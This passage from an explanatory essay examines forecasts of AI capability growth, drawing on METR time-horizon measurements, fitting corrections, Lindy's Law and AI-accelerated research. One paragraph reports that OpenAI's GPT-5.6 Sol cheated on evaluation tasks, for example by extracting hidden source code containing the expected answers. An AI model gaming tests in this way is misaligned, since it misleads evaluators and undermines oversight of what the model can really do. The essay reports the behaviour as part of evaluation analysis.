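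Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one. In between, its growth rate falls as each part flattens and can never rise, whereas METR's horizons sped up in 2024. The fitted model allows for this by counting the gain from reasoning only for systems that have it, so the speed-up comes from the arrival of a new technique. Whether growth continues then depends on whether another technique arrives, which they leave to experts in the field.

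The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the work as a position paper under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still gives its goal as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, rather than making a rigorous forecast. The evidence supports that modest aim much better than the new title.

### The last points in the series

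The newest models matter most for judging whether growth is speeding up, and METR measures them least well. In March 2026 it corrected a penalty in its fitting procedure that had made the curve of success against task length too shallow, which made the strongest models' estimated horizons too long. METR reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or four to six weeks of growth at the two faster rates in the January table.

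Other reasonable choices have larger effects. The next table shows several of them for Claude Opus 4.6.

| How METR calculated the horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
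| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour figure is odd, because better results on short tasks should not shorten a horizon. Under the formula, a strong model should succeed at very short tasks almost every time. Occasional failures on these tasks make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

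Removing the public tasks shortens the horizon because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few long machine-learning problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, a handful of tasks can substantially change the measured horizon.

Task lengths are uncertain because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be the ones it overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR is very unsure how large the correction should be, and can't rule out anything from zero to a 60% reduction in leading models' horizons. These errors had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so they could create an upward bend at the end of the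 series.

Two later measurements were even harder to make. In one, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The 95% range spans 2.7 doublings, which equals eight months of growth at the fastest of METR's three rates and seventeen months at the slowest.

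METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got a horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treats attempts in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested with the same software. The next table compares each value with GPT-5's January estimate of 214 minutes.

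| Horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | Doublings since GPT-5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 1.7 | 194 days |
| 71 hours | 4.3 | 75 days |
| more than 270 hours | more than 6.2 | less than 52 days |

The lowest value puts growth almost exactly back at its average pace since 2019, while either of the others makes it faster than in any row of the January table. How cheating is scored therefore affects the apparent shape of the curve more than six years of earlier data do.

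### New measurements in autumn 2026

The series has less data after June. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, it used five separate tasks instead of the full set. METR warns on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late or skip them. Epoch's index covers newer systems. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, so which model is at the frontier depends on the tests chosen.

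On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest update, which adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Progress is weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. An exponential for automatically scored programming tasks is therefore not a forecast for research as a whole.

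Records of real work provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are the typical task lengths in the two groups, METR's formula converts these percentages to a rough horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below METR's figures for the leading models, but growth by a factor of 2.6 in seven months implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's estimate for data since 2023. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* stresses that at the higher success rate of 80%, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than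 forecasts based on METR's chart. The rough calculation also shows slow growth at 80%, from about 13 minutes to 16, although those lengths are well outside the range of the two groups.

Earlier in November, METR had examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

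Zvi adds that the public models alone could also be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the growth rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Readers can't fully check that, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the doubled pace is right, comparing two periods gives only two average rates, which don't show whether the rate kept rising within the later period, as a hyperbola would require.

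### Trends and mechanisms

Because the data do not determine which curve is right, some forecasters presume by default that the trend will continue. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects cases in which experts predicted a levelling-off too early. For example, forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to slow, but it continued. The essay puts Ge and colleagues' S-curve at the top of its list.

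For a process that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s/(T + s).

The presumption also depends on the choice of anchor year. Counting AI progress from 2019 gives T = 7, so the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But the essay also says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was in 2024, T is about 2 and the chance is about 50%.

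The 1960 population equation fitted a hyperbola to almost two thousand years of estimates. Under Lindy's Law, the hyperbola would have had about a 0.1% chance of failing within two years, which is roughly when growth began to slow. One case can't refute a rule about averages, and the essay's own examples are also a selection. But knowing why birth rates had already fallen in richer countries was a better guide to whether the trend would change than the length of the record.

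Lindy's Law also implies that the trend in METR's chart will probably continue, without determining which trend that is. The exponential continues if the doubling time stays constant, and the quadratic continues if doubling times keep shrinking. The two forecasts are close over the next few months, so it is sensible to presume that recent growth will continue over that period. That presumption doesn't determine which forecast to use for a date such as 2030.

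According to the essay, it is better to forecast from a mechanism where one is available, and anyone who predicts a plateau should supply one. People who predict a blow-up should do the same. But a forecast based on a mechanism can still be wrong. The argument about reinforcement learning predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic points to faster growth since late 2025. The slowdown could still come in 2027, or a second source of growth could have hidden it.

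A mechanism does provide something to measure besides the curve. If AI research by AI systems is producing a hyperbola, that research should contribute more to the pace of progress as the systems improve. Repeating METR's assessment at Anthropic in 2027, with less of the evidence redacted, would test that more directly than another point on the horizon chart. A constant contribution would fit a single change of slope, even if horizons were still doubling every few months.
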